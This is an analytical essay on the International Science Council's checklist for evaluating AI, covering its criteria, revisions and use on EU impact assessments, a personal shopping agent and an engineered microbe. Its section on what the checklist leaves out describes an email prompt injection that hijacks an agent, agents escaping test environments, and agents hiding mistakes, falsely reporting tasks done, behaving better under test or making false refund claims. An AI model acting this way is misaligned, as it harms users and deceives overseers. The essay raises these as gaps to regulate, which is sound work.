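# The International Science Council's framework for evaluating AI and other rapidly developing technologies

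## Why the International Science Council wrote a checklist

The International Science Council's *A guide for policy-makers* (2024) is a short document built around a table of questions. A government, regulator or company deciding what to do about a new technology can use the table to ask, for instance, whom the technology will affect, what it may do to privacy or public debate, and how much energy it will consume. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main case, but the drafters also meant the questions for other fast-moving fields, such as synthetic biology and quantum technology. The guide updates a discussion paper from October 2023, the council's *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023). In both texts, the council calls the table an "analytical framework" and a checklist.

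The International Science Council (ISC) is a non-governmental organisation in Paris whose members are scientific organisations. It formed in July 2018, when the International Council for Science (ICSU), which represented the natural sciences, merged with the International Social Science Council (ISSC). According to ICSU and ISSC's *The ISSC-ICSU merger process*, the merger brought together 40 international scientific unions and associations and more than 140 national and regional bodies, such as academies and research councils. The ISC had more than 250 members by the time of its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

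Members' dues bring in about €3 million a year and made up about 64% of the ISC's income in 2024, according to its *ISC Dues Revision Working Group Report* (2025). Nearly 92% of the dues come from members that represent a country or territory. Most of these are academies of science, but about 20 are research councils or research-performing organisations and five are government ministries. About 85% of the dues from this group come from 15% of its members.

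### The gap between principles and practice

Two New Zealanders, Peter Gluckman and Hema Sridhar, drafted both texts. Gluckman, president of the ISC until October 2026, had earlier been chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime ministers. Sridhar had been chief science adviser at the country's Ministry of Defence before moving to the University of Auckland. When they wrote the discussion paper in 2023, UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission had already issued principles for AI. The G20 group of large economies had adopted a set in 2019, drawn from the OECD's, according to an opinion piece in ThePrint. Legislators were also working on binding rules, above all in the European Union, whose AI Act was then in draft.

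Gluckman and Sridhar thought that too little connected the principles to the rules. In their view, nobody had set out the full range of matters a regulator has to consider to turn a principle into a rule. They called this an "ontological gap", though "principles-to-practice gap" is a clearer name for such a practical problem.

Suppose a firm offers a health ministry a chatbot that tells patients whether their symptoms need a doctor. Everyone in the ministry accepts the common principle that AI should be transparent, but the official who has to approve or refuse the chatbot still does not know to whom it should be transparent (the patient, the nurse or an outside auditor), whether an on-screen warning is enough, or what to do if the firm declines to describe its training data. The checklist gives the official better questions to ask, including whether users receive information that lets them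 understand the system's outputs and limitations, and whether claims about personalised health care meet regulatory standards. The ministry still has to decide how much information is enough, so the checklist only partly turns the principle into a rule.

Gluckman was blunter in *Speech at the launch of international technology framework*, telling his audience in Paris that high-level principles are easy to write and have little practical effect. He called talk of generic regulation "almost meaningless" for a technology that moves so fast, because it leaves open what one would regulate and why. The two texts add some reasons why AI is hard to govern in these ways. Companies release digital products soon after they develop them, some properties come to light only after release, and very different users put the same system to very different uses. Salvatore Aricò, the ISC's chief executive, wrote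 in his foreword to the ISC's web edition of the discussion paper that he wanted a framework that would stand between society's acceptance of a technology and its possible regulation.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the drafters offer little evidence for it. They cite no survey of regulators and don't show where a regulator got stuck using a published set of principles. The EU was also a counterexample by April 2024, since it had moved well beyond voluntary principles. Gluckman and Sridhar acknowledge this move in the guide, describing the AI Act and similar laws as more enforceable but "somewhat narrow". Their case for a broad list therefore came to depend more on the narrowness of the new rules than on an absence of rules.

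### The assessor that the ISC declined to become

Scientists could also have offered governments an international study of rapid technological change and its effects. In March 2023, Rees, Sondhi and VijayRaghavan (2023), in *G20 must set up an international panel on technological change*, urged the G20, which India was then chairing, to start one. Martin Rees is a former president of the Royal Society and a co-founder of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk; Shivaji Sondhi is a physicist at Oxford; K. VijayRaghavan is a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. They returned to their proposal in the Hindustan Times' *Dealing with the tsunami of AI and other new tech* (2026). According to the extract reprinted in TelecomLive's *Dealing with the tsunami of AI and other new tech*, they had reasoned that the major economic and scientific powers needed a shared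 understanding of what was happening before they could act effectively.

In the guide, Gluckman and Sridhar cite the March 2023 article only in a footnote to a sentence about the fears that AI provokes. They do not discuss the panel it proposed.

According to Gluckman, "leading scientists" approached him eighteen months before the launch of the guide and asked whether the ISC would act as an independent assessor of AI technologies. If his dating is exact, that was in the autumn of 2022, some months before the G20 article appeared. Gluckman did not name the scientists. The ISC thanks Rees, Sondhi and VijayRaghavan in both texts for their part in the consultation, but no source identifies them as the people who made the request.

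Gluckman found the idea "superficially appealing", but after discussions in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels, he and his colleagues concluded that it was impractical. They also concluded that everyone they spoke to was overlooking the gap between principles and regulation. The discussion paper gives a somewhat different account, in which "a number of academics and policy experts" propose that the ISC produce and maintain a checklist, and a non-governmental assessment process is only an option that the council considered along the way. The two accounts are compatible if the request for an assessor came first and the discussions that followed led to the proposal for a checklist, but neither Gluckman nor the ISC says which came first.

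They also do not explain what made the role impractical. One possible reason is the ISC's limited budget. An assessor of AI would need standing groups of experts, new reports every year or so and probably some access to companies' unreleased systems. The ISC receives €3 million a year in dues, which make up 64% of its income, so it has under €5 million a year for all its work, from polar research to science diplomacy. This is an inference, and the people Gluckman consulted may have had other objections, such as a lack of authority over companies or governments' reluctance to accept an outside verdict.

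Others at the time thought an assessor was both practical and urgent. On 27 October 2023, within days of the ISC's discussion paper, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, proposed a new organisation modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which periodically reviews climate science for governments. The new panel would assess and validate the scientific evidence on what AI systems can do. The UN General Assembly later created its own scientific panel on AI, so the ISC's finding is best read as a judgement about what the ISC itself could do.

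### The argument for a list

Gluckman and Sridhar begin their case for a checklist by claiming, in the discussion paper, that the voices in the debate came largely from industry or the major technological powers. They cite nothing in support. The proposal by Suleyman and colleagues fits this description, since its seven signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. But the bodies whose principles Gluckman and Sridhar list are intergovernmental, and UNESCO in particular represents nearly every country in the world. The G20 article came from three scientists. It might be fairer to say that companies and a few governments had most of the influence over AI, rather than most of the voices in the debate, but that claim would also need evidence.

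The drafters then argue that the work called for an independent body with a plural membership, and that the ISC is one. They have a good case on plurality of disciplines, because the council combines the natural and social sciences on a world scale. Their language on independence became firmer between the two versions. In 2023 they wrote that any framework should "ideally" be developed independently of government and industry, and in 2024 they stated that theirs had been.

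The available facts support the drafters' claim to be independent of industry. The funders that the International Science Council thanks for additional support in 2025 include no technology company, and none of the people it names as consulted on the guide is listed with a company affiliation. The funders do include two government bodies, New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment and the United States' National Science Foundation. Dues for national members also rise with a country's share of world GDP. On the council's 2025 dues scale, the one member in the top band, for economies with more than 20% of world GDP, owes €603,365, and the one member in the next band owes €262,788. Only the United States and China, the two leading technological powers, have economies of those sizes, so their scientific bodies contribute more than a quarter of all dues. None of this shows that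 any government or paying member influenced the checklist, and a national academy is not a ministry. But the council's sources of income cannot establish that the drafters worked "independent of government", so readers have to take that claim on trust.

Finally, the Council argues that a checklist others can use is worth more than another assessor. This is a sound practical point, because a checklist does not compete with anybody. The Council offers it for use "during any formal assessment processes that emerge", so it would remain useful whether or not the G20, the UN or anyone else set up a panel. A ministry can also use it without waiting for an international agreement.

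Gluckman and Sridhar became slightly more cautious about whether a checklist leads to better decisions. They wrote in the discussion paper that better decisions "are more likely" if the user considers every domain, but in the guide that they "seem more likely". Neither text refers to any research on checklists, although there is a good deal of it from surgery and aviation. Gluckman instead compared the list to the one a pilot has to go through even when she thinks there is nothing to ask. The comparison explains why the ISC wants users to look at every row. It is weaker as evidence that the checklist improves decisions, because the items on a pilot's list have known correct settings, while a question such as whether a technology will entrench political views has no known correct answer.

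The drafters also cite "overwhelming" feedback from readers that such an analysis was necessary, and significant support from experts and policymakers, but they do not say how many people replied or how many disagreed. In 2023 the ISC concluded that its most useful contribution would be to "produce and maintain" the framework, but the 2024 version says only "produce". The change matters because the drafters describe the list as adaptive and evolving, so someone will have to keep it up to date.

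### Sources, consultation and launch

Gluckman and Sridhar name two earlier documents as the main sources of the checklist. One is *Understanding wellbeing in the context of rapid digital and associated transformations*, which Gluckman and Kristiann Allen wrote in 2018 for the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), an ISC-affiliated network concerned with how scientific advice reaches governments. In his speech, Gluckman traced the checklist to work that the OECD had asked his New Zealand team to do through INGSA on how to think about the interface between technology and society; he presumably meant this report. The other source is the 2022 *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI systems*, a scheme for describing AI systems by features such as their data, model, task and economic setting.

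The checklist draws on the INGSA report mainly for how technology affects people and their societies, and on the OECD scheme for how to describe the system itself, though the OECD scheme also covers effects on people. In the key to the web edition, the International Science Council traces every row to the INGSA report, the OECD scheme or a third group of new entries. Gluckman and Sridhar thought both earlier documents were too narrow for this purpose because of when and why they were written, and wanted a single list that covered short-term and long-term issues. Using these documents gave the checklist a firmer basis than brainstorming would have. But Gluckman co-wrote one of them, and the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published the other.

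The ISC names sixteen people consulted on the discussion paper and adds one more, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, in the guide. Besides the three who wrote the G20 article, they include Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the Université de Montréal; Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology; Rémi Quirion, the president of INGSA; and Chor Pharn Lee of the strategic foresight unit in the Singapore prime minister's office. Seven of the seventeen are listed with a British university or the Royal Society, and none with an institution in Africa, Latin America or China. The ISC also thanks "many others" without naming them, so the full consultation may have been broader. In the discussion paper, it raised the possibility of a diverse expert working group to develop the checklist further if the response warranted one. It does not mention such a group in the guide,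 where it credits the drafting to the same two people.

The ISC timed both releases to coincide with meetings of governments. It published the discussion paper in October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, according to *Call for framework to evaluate new AI tech* by Koi Tū, the Auckland think tank that Gluckman directs and Sridhar advises. The ISC took comments until 31 December. It announced the guide in *Unlocking the Future* (2024) on 22 April 2024, on the eve of a meeting of OECD science and technology ministers. The launch was a reception at the New Zealand embassy in Paris, with the country's science minister, Judith Collins, as special guest, according to Koi Tū's *NZ researchers drive work on international AI framework*. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, credited the guide to Koi Tū in *'Good and bad purposes' of new tech examined in new report* (2024)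 and mentioned the ISC only as the body that Gluckman presided over.

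## What the checklist asks and how it was revised

The checklist is a table whose three columns list, from left to right, a dimension of impact (such as civic life), a criterion (such as the rule of law) and one or more sample questions. Gluckman and Sridhar sort the criteria into five categories. Wellbeing has three dimensions (the individual, society and civic life), technology has three (data and input, model, and task and output), and the economy, geopolitics and the environment have one each.

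The guide's table has 74 criteria, compared with 66 in the discussion paper. The last three columns below follow the colour key in the International Science Council's web edition.

| Dimension | Criteria in 2023 | Criteria in 2024 | Of these, from the OECD | From the INGSA report | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 14 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Society | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Economic context | 7 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
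| Civic life | 4 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Geopolitical context | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Data and input | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Model | 12 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Task and output | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 66 | 74 | 38 | 17 | 19 |

The colours are not fully reliable. The ISC credits the OECD with a row on the manipulation of a user's identity or values, but the OECD's (2022) summary list of criteria has no such entry.

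### From the individual to the environment

The sixteen criteria for the individual begin with how well the likely users understand the system, whom else it will affect, and whether users can opt out or challenge an output. The next criteria cover human rights, wellbeing and job losses. Later ones cover changes to people's attention spans and to how they acquire interpersonal skills, as well as pressure to present an idealised self. One much broader criterion is whether large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and artificial general intelligence could change the course of human evolution.

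The checklist has six criteria under Society. They include whether a system will reduce meaningful human contact, whether it will make ideas once considered antisocial seem normal, and whether people's usual ways of telling what is true will still work.

Some of the nine criteria under economic context describe the setting, such as the industry that will use the system and how widely it will spread. Others concern consequences for a whole country, such as whether a failure would disrupt essential services or whether the technology could weaken core functions of the state (the checklist's example is reserve banks).

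The seven criteria on civic life cover institutions and public debate. Users consider who would be accountable if an algorithm caused harm, whether political views will become more entrenched, and whether anyone could misappropriate Indigenous knowledge. The seven geopolitical criteria include possible military uses of a civilian system and the chance that a state or a large technology company could use data to control another country's population. The two environmental criteria are whether a system uses more energy and other resources than it saves, and whether its energy comes from renewable sources or fossil fuels.

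### The technical rows

The remaining 27 criteria describe the system itself. The data and input criteria cover whether the data are personal, how large the dataset is and whether it is representative. The model criteria cover whether the model is open-source or proprietary, whether it keeps changing after release, and whether people can get enough information to understand its outputs and limits. The task and output criteria cover how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can decide when and how to use it, and whether standards exist for evaluating its output.

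All but one of these rows come from the OECD's classification scheme, which explains why many of them have no good or bad answer. For example, a model may be generative (it produces new material) or discriminative (it sorts existing material into classes). The OECD follows many of its criteria with a short note, linked to its AI principles, on why they matter for policy. Gluckman and Sridhar left those notes out, so readers know to ask whether a dataset is structured or unstructured but have to work out for themselves what the answer means for policy.

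The drafters also left out the OECD's warning that objective and consistent information may be hard to find for some criteria. The OECD based this warning partly on inconsistent answers from people who tried out the scheme. The warning applies to eleven of the guide's technical rows, including those on data quality, ownership of the model and methods of evaluation. A regulator could easily take a blank in one of these rows as a sign that a company is hiding something, even though blanks are common.

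Wellbeing and technology account for 56 of the 74 criteria, or about three-quarters. This probably reflects the sources more than any judgement about importance, because the INGSA report and the OECD scheme offered long ready-made lists on these subjects. Neither supplied any of the nine rows on geopolitics and the environment. The environment is covered least well, with two rows that are mainly about energy, which suits data centres. Neither row covers harm to living things, which someone would want to consider first when assessing an engineered microbe, one of the other technologies the drafters had in mind.

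### Rules for reading the table

The International Science Council gives no criterion priority over another and asks users to examine them all, though they may quickly set aside any that turn out to be irrelevant. The questions are only examples, which users should expand to fit their own circumstances. According to a footnote, the technological criteria, which make up more than a third of the table, are specific to AI and will need revision for other technologies.

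Users should also separate general issues with a platform from those that arise in a particular application. For a health ministry's symptom chatbot, the platform is the underlying language model. Questions about the model's training data have the same answers for every product that uses it, but whether patients can opt out depends on the ministry's service. A government could therefore answer the platform questions once and share the results between departments. But the ISC does not mark which rows belong to which group, so each user has to sort them.

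The checklist has no weights, scores or thresholds, no recommended order of work and no procedure for reaching a verdict. The drafters left these out deliberately because they did not want to lay down a system of regulation, and they leave governments to define acceptable levels of risk. Gluckman said at the launch that the guide was not meant to be "either dogmatic or definitive". The OECD, by contrast, saw its own scheme as a possible basis for a weighted risk-assessment tool.

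Sridhar's description of the framework became more modest too. In ITP's *NZ researchers propose framework to bridge gap between AI principles and governance* (2023), she said it gave "a layer of objectiveness" to a subjective area. By the launch of the guide, according to Koi Tū, this had become "a layer of structure". The later wording is more accurate, because two officials can give the same answers to all 74 criteria and still disagree about whether to approve a product if one cares more about better public health and the other about discrimination.

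Adding up the worrying answers would count some harms two or three times, because the checklist's rows overlap. Readers of the discussion paper pointed out that some effects belong in several categories, and the International Science Council (ISC) gives disinformation as an example. The guide lists it under self-worth, geopolitics and the manipulation of identity. Over-reliance on a system is a concern under both autonomy and human-machine interaction. The ISC offers the table as an editable Excel sheet, so a ministry can add its own weights, but it should merge the overlapping rows first.

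### Rows added, dropped and reworded

Between the two versions, Gluckman and Sridhar added ten criteria and removed two. The civic life section grew the most, from four rows to seven, with the addition of Indigenous knowledge, the scientific system (including research integrity and trust in science) and social licence, which means public acceptance of a particular use. The drafters explain that concern had grown about AI's effects on critical institutions and on different systems of knowledge.

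Geopolitics gained rows on dual use (civilian and military) and the fragmentation of the global order into blocs with incompatible rules. The environment gained the row on energy sources. The other new rows cover the digital divide and interoperability, under economic context, and self-expression and human-machine interaction, under the individual. The technical dimensions kept the same 27 rows.

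The 2024 version dropped two criteria, equity and trade agreements. Trade is still covered in the interoperability row, where users consider whether national or global silos will inhibit free trade. On equity, the International Science Council had asked in the 2023 discussion paper whether a technology would reduce or increase inequalities of any kind, such as economic, social, educational or geographical ones. But the closest replacement, the digital divide, covers only whether digital inequalities will get worse. If an automated pricing system raised costs for poorer households with good internet access, the user could have recorded this under equity in 2023. In 2024 the user would have to raise it under human rights, where fairness is one of the examples, or under individual wellbeing.

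The guide also shortens the evaluation row. In 2023, users had to find out whether standards or methods existed to evaluate a system's output "or deal with unforeseen emergent properties". The guide keeps only the first half, which matches the OECD's original wording. It doesn't explain the cut, which is hard to reconcile with its continued warning that some properties of AI may become apparent only after release. Other rows cover whether a model changes in the field and whether anyone can predict jumps in its capabilities, but none now covers what a company or regulator would do about unforeseen properties.

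Smaller wording changes shifted the checklist's emphasis towards harm. Ten rows in the discussion paper explicitly allowed for an effect in either direction, such as whether public discourse would become "more or less polarized", but only six rows in the guide do. The rows on human rights and wellbeing both lost the phrase "and in what direction", and the row on news media now mentions only greater polarisation.

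Some of this tilt towards harms was there from the start. Gluckman and Allen's INGSA report had separate columns for opportunities and unintended consequences, and described what each part of life was changing from and towards. The ISC's table has a single column of questions, many of them drawn from the consequences. The oddest result is the new row "Opportunities for self-expression and self-actualization", whose questions concern only self-doubt, artifice and false claims of expertise. Gluckman and Allen had listed these as drawbacks, beside benefits such as greater freedom of expression and easier entry into a chosen field. In his launch speech, Gluckman said the checklist covered both positive and negative dimensions, but users who want a fair account of the benefits will have to add many of the questions themselves.

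A few revisions tied the general rows more closely to AI. The 2023 question about human evolution was whether "the technology" could change it, while the 2024 version was about language models and artificial general intelligence. Yet Gluckman also offers the framework for gene editing, according to Koi Tū, and that technology affects human evolution much more directly. The drafters also changed the question about technology companies from whether they "will" wield power once reserved for nation-states to whether they already do.

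The revision was not always careful. A clear question about whether reliance on a system might marginalise "sections of society" now refers to "culturally relevant sectional ties of society", which is hard to interpret. The PDF and web editions of the guide also label the same question differently, as "Digital colonization" in the PDF and "Digital competition" on the web. The PDF's label is better because the question is about controlling other countries' populations and undermining their jurisdiction.

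### The working group and the case studies

The ISC also dropped its aim of maintaining the framework and its proposal for an expert working group. It had wanted the group's expertise to range from technology assessment and public policy to sociology and futures studies.

That list of fields is still in the guide, in almost the same words, but it now describes the areas where the framework is relevant. The ISC gives no reason for dropping the group, even though it described the response to the discussion paper as overwhelming. It also doesn't name anyone to keep the checklist up to date or set a date for a review.

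The checklist dates quickly. The ISC added ten criteria and dropped two within six months. Sridhar told ITP that users could record an assessment and return to it a year or two later to see which risks had materialised and whether their safeguards were still appropriate. With a fixed list, they could do this only for the risks included in April 2024.

Some readers had suggested that the International Science Council include case studies to test the framework and show how to use it in different settings. The council declined because case studies would be "a significant undertaking" and might narrow people's ideas of what the framework was for. It thought policymakers should do this work themselves, with experts who know the particular country or setting.

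The worry about narrowing is reasonable, since one long example about a medical chatbot might well have led a trade negotiator to conclude that the guide was not for her. Several short examples from different fields would have reduced that risk. They would also have helped to test whether the questions work, a benefit that the ISC's reasons do not address. In its launch announcement, the ISC called the checklist "a validated taxonomy", but in the guide it says only that the framework could help establish one. Neither text describes a test that would justify the stronger claim. The OECD, by contrast, had people outside its expert group classify AI systems with a draft of its scheme, and rephrased several questions after their feedback.

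## How the checklist works on a real case, and its limits

In its guide, the International Science Council proposes seven uses for the checklist. A government could use it to turn broad principles into a national AI strategy, inform impact assessments, anticipate new risks, and test its ethical principles against a wide range of effects. It could also compare existing laws and standards with the checklist to find gaps, decide how its own departments should use AI, and structure a public debate about which uses of AI people will accept.

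The checklist is probably best suited to finding gaps in laws and standards. A row with no law or standard beside it is useful to find, even if officials disagree about how much the gap matters. The checklist is poorly suited to defining risk thresholds for government departments, which the ISC also suggests, because it contains no thresholds. Impact assessment is the easiest use to check because the drafters tie it to a particular law.

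### Impact assessments under the EU AI Act

The International Science Council suggests that the checklist could be a foundation for impact assessments under the EU AI Act. The Act's two main duties of this kind, in Articles 9 and 27, concern only systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, and neither applies yet. The Council therefore overstates the law when it says that the Act makes organisations that provide AI tools, or adopt AI in their processes, carry out an impact assessment.

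Article 9 binds providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis of the draft law, treats the article as the Act's key provision on risk management. A provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the system, and repeat these steps throughout the system's life. These duties are closer to product safety engineering than to a study of how a technology may affect society.

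The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some deployers, the organisations that use a system, to carry out an impact assessment. The duty falls on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A clothing retailer that screens job applicants with AI is therefore using a high-risk system but does not have to carry out an Article 27 assessment.

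The duties were due to start applying in August 2026. Less than a month before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 27 concerns only the Annex III uses, so it will apply from December 2027. A related duty, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, has applied since August 2025.

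Suppose a city council plans to use AI to decide who receives housing support and must carry out an Article 27 assessment. It has to identify the groups that the system will affect and the specific harms they may suffer. The checklist helps with this because it has rows on affected stakeholders, human rights, privacy, wellbeing and the marginalisation of groups. It also has a row on human oversight, which the assessment must cover too.

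But the council must also describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The checklist covers little of this beyond whether people can challenge an output. Many of its other rows, such as those on energy and geopolitical competition, don't obviously belong in an assessment of fundamental rights. The council must then report its results to a supervisory authority on a template that the EU's AI Office has to develop, so it could not submit the checklist instead.

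The checklist would still help with the part on harms. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, notes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amended law lets these assessments refer to existing data protection assessments. It worries that organisations will use this as a shortcut and look only at data protection. A council that had gone through the checklist's rows on the individual and society would find that harder to do. National authorities might also demand stricter scrutiny than the minimum, which *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues Article 27 leaves them free to do.

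### A personal agent that reads mail and shops

Many consumer products, such as personal AI agents, fall outside Article 27. In 2025, OpenAI gave paying subscribers agents that browse the web. Suppose a consumer regulator is deciding whether an OpenAI agent that reads its user's email, browses the web and buys things needs special conditions. The table applies nine of the checklist's criteria to this case.

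| Criterion | What it brings up | What the regulator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users' AI competency | Whether subscribers realise that the agent may act on an email it has misread | Tests with ordinary users |
| Impacted stakeholders | People who write to the user have not agreed to let an agent read their messages | Advice from the data protection authority |
| Optionality | Whether a user can block purchases but keep the email functions, or undo an order | A trial of the product and the law on refunds |
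| Privacy | Who must protect an address or card number once the agent gives it to a shop | The company's records of where data go |
| Autonomy | Whether users stop checking what the agent buys | Data on how habits change over several months |
| Rule of law | Who pays for a wrong order: the user, OpenAI or the shop | Contract law, court rulings or a new rule |
| System's level of autonomy | Which steps the agent takes without approval | Activity logs and a decision on which steps need approval |
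| Degree of human involvement | Whether the user can step in before a payment | Evidence that people read a confirmation before they click |
| Evaluation | Whether standards exist for judging the agent's work | Independent test results and an acceptable error rate |

The stakeholders row may be the most useful, because a consumer regulator naturally thinks first of the customer, and this row draws attention to everyone who emails the customer. The autonomy row also points to something a regulator could miss, since over-reliance develops slowly and would not appear in a short product test.

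Several rows lead to the same measure, a spending limit above which the user has to approve a purchase. None of them helps the regulator choose between a limit of €20 and one of €200. The regulator would need to know how often the agent makes mistakes, what they cost, and how much convenience users would lose if they had to approve more purchases. It would then have to decide how much loss is acceptable.

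Some of this evidence may not exist. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out that the likelihood and severity of many AI risks are hard to estimate because there is little history, the models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict their behaviour in use. They cite recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. They describe an approach in which policymakers reduce vulnerabilities and limit the spread of harm instead of relying only on predictions. For a shopping agent, this could mean a low spending limit and a day to cancel any order, which would reduce the loss from each mistake whatever the error rate. The checklist can lead a regulator to the problem, but it does not include this way of choosing a remedy.

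The regulator would also have to find out which authority enforces the AI Act in this case. Under the European Union's amended rules, only the AI Office can enforce the Act against a provider that makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, with some exceptions. This would normally cover an OpenAI agent running on an OpenAI model. A national market surveillance authority that suspected a breach could ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office would have four months to say whether it would act. Ordinary consumer law would still apply.

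### What the rows leave out

A consumer regulator would probably want to know whether shops can pay to have the agent favour their goods. The checklist has a row called "Business model", but its questions are about which business function uses the system and whether the setting is private, public or non-profit. They don't cover how the provider makes its money.

Security is a more serious omission. An agent that reads email can receive a message written to hijack it, for example with a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements. The checklist covers the disruption of essential services and the misuse of data by states and companies, but no row directly covers attacks on the system itself.

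The checklist also has no row covering an agent that deceives the people overseeing it. The closest row, on manipulation, concerns the user's identity and values and the spread of disinformation. The criterion on human involvement covers whether someone can oversee the system and decide when to use it, but this is a safeguard only if the overseer can see what the agent has done. A regulator would also want to know whether an agent might hide a mistake, falsely report a task as complete, or behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

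The checklist also treats the system mostly as something that one person or organisation uses, but a shopping agent may soon deal with sellers' agents, delivery agents and other customers' agents. If the shopping agent falsely claimed that goods had arrived damaged and a seller's agent granted a refund, the shopping agent might make more false claims. Testing the shopping agent alone would not reveal this.

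The checklist has rows on whether a system combines several models and whether a model changes through contact with data in the field. These rows might lead a careful user to consider the influence of other agents, but most users would need to know about the problem already.

The drafters can reply that users should expand the list themselves. This works well for local knowledge. A consumer regulator knows about hidden commissions and can easily add a row on them. It works less well for new technical risks, because people use a checklist partly to be reminded of things they would otherwise miss. A regulator who has never thought about how agents might influence one another will not add a row on it, so someone who follows the research would have to add it to the central list.

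### An engineered microbe

The International Science Council calls the framework "immediately transferable" to synthetic biology and quantum technology, and Gluckman said at the launch that it would need only "minor amendments". According to a footnote in the guide, however, the 27 technical rows will need revision, which does not fit well with either description.

If a company wanted to release an engineered soil microbe to reduce farmers' need for fertiliser, many of the checklist's social rows would work well. The regulator would want to know whom the release affects, whether the public accepts it, whether the technique has military uses and whether the company has misused Indigenous knowledge. The row on opting out may be even more useful than it is for AI, since a neighbouring farmer cannot keep the microbe out of her soil.

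But the technical half of the checklist describes AI systems, and a regulator would learn very little about the microbe by asking about the scale of a dataset or whether a model is generative. That half would need new rows on whether the organism can survive and multiply outside the field, whether it can pass its genes to other species, and whether anyone could remove it afterwards. These are the central safety questions for such a product, so adding them would be a substantial change. The social half is largely independent of the technology being assessed.

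### Whether checklists help

The drafters also claim that a checklist has "inherent value" because it makes users consider every domain. Gluckman compares the ISC's list to a pilot's checklist, but a pilot's checklist mainly prevents a trained person from forgetting a step she knows how to do. An official using the ISC's list may remember every subject and still answer badly, because the evidence is thin or the question is too broad.

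Surgery offers better evidence than aviation, because researchers have measured what happened to patients after hospitals adopted checklists. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item list at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications in hospital from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no separate control group, so other improvements at the hospitals may account for part of the gain.

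Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found a much smaller effect. They studied 101 hospitals, comparing 109,341 procedures in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with 106,370 in the three months after. The adjusted rate of death within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. A benefit is still possible, because the data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise.

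One explanation is that people can complete a checklist without really using it. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly on their use of the list, and they reported very high compliance. In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial on the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that staff had probably not really used the list. A ministry could likewise fill in all 74 rows of the ISC's table after it had made its decision.

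Surgical checklists should also be easier to get right, because a team can quickly check items such as the patient's identity and the sponge count. The ISC's list is almost four times as long as the one Haynes and colleagues tested, and many of its questions have no agreed answer. If the short list worked in some places and had no clear effect in others, the value of the long one almost certainly depends on who uses it, at what stage and with how much time.

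### Testing the list, and two alternatives

The International Science Council would need more than the consultation it has reported so far to produce the "validated common taxonomy" it hopes for. Experts who comment on a draft can point out missing subjects or unclear questions, but their comments do not show whether officials notice more with the checklist than without it. A small trial could test this by giving two groups of officials the same file on a product, giving only one group the checklist, and having independent experts compare the concerns each group raised. The organisers could also check whether officials working separately gave similar answers.

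Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built and tested a related tool in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. Their software measures how strongly a policy text emphasises aims such as safety, civil rights or competition. They interviewed 24 experts and calibrated the tool on 91 model policies. They then ran it on 883 American documents and spot-checked its classifications against the subject tags in a Georgetown University database. This light test compares the tool's output with an outside source, but it does not show whether any of the policies work.

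Other frameworks fill some of the gaps in the ISC's list. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) sets out steps that end in a decision. Policymakers first set the mandate, the participants and the rules, including what happens if people cannot agree. The participants, who include affected people, independent experts and the system's developers, then judge whether the system expands or restricts people's capabilities and opportunities. Finally, the policymakers apply the agreed rules and publish their decision with the reasons and any remaining disagreements.

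For the shopping agent, Fourie's approach would give the consumer regulator the procedure that the checklist lacks. It would also give more attention to benefits, such as the help an agent could offer someone who finds websites hard to use. It would take time, as Fourie acknowledges. The two approaches fit together fairly well, because the regulator could use the ISC's rows as the agenda for the discussion and Fourie's steps to bring it to an end.

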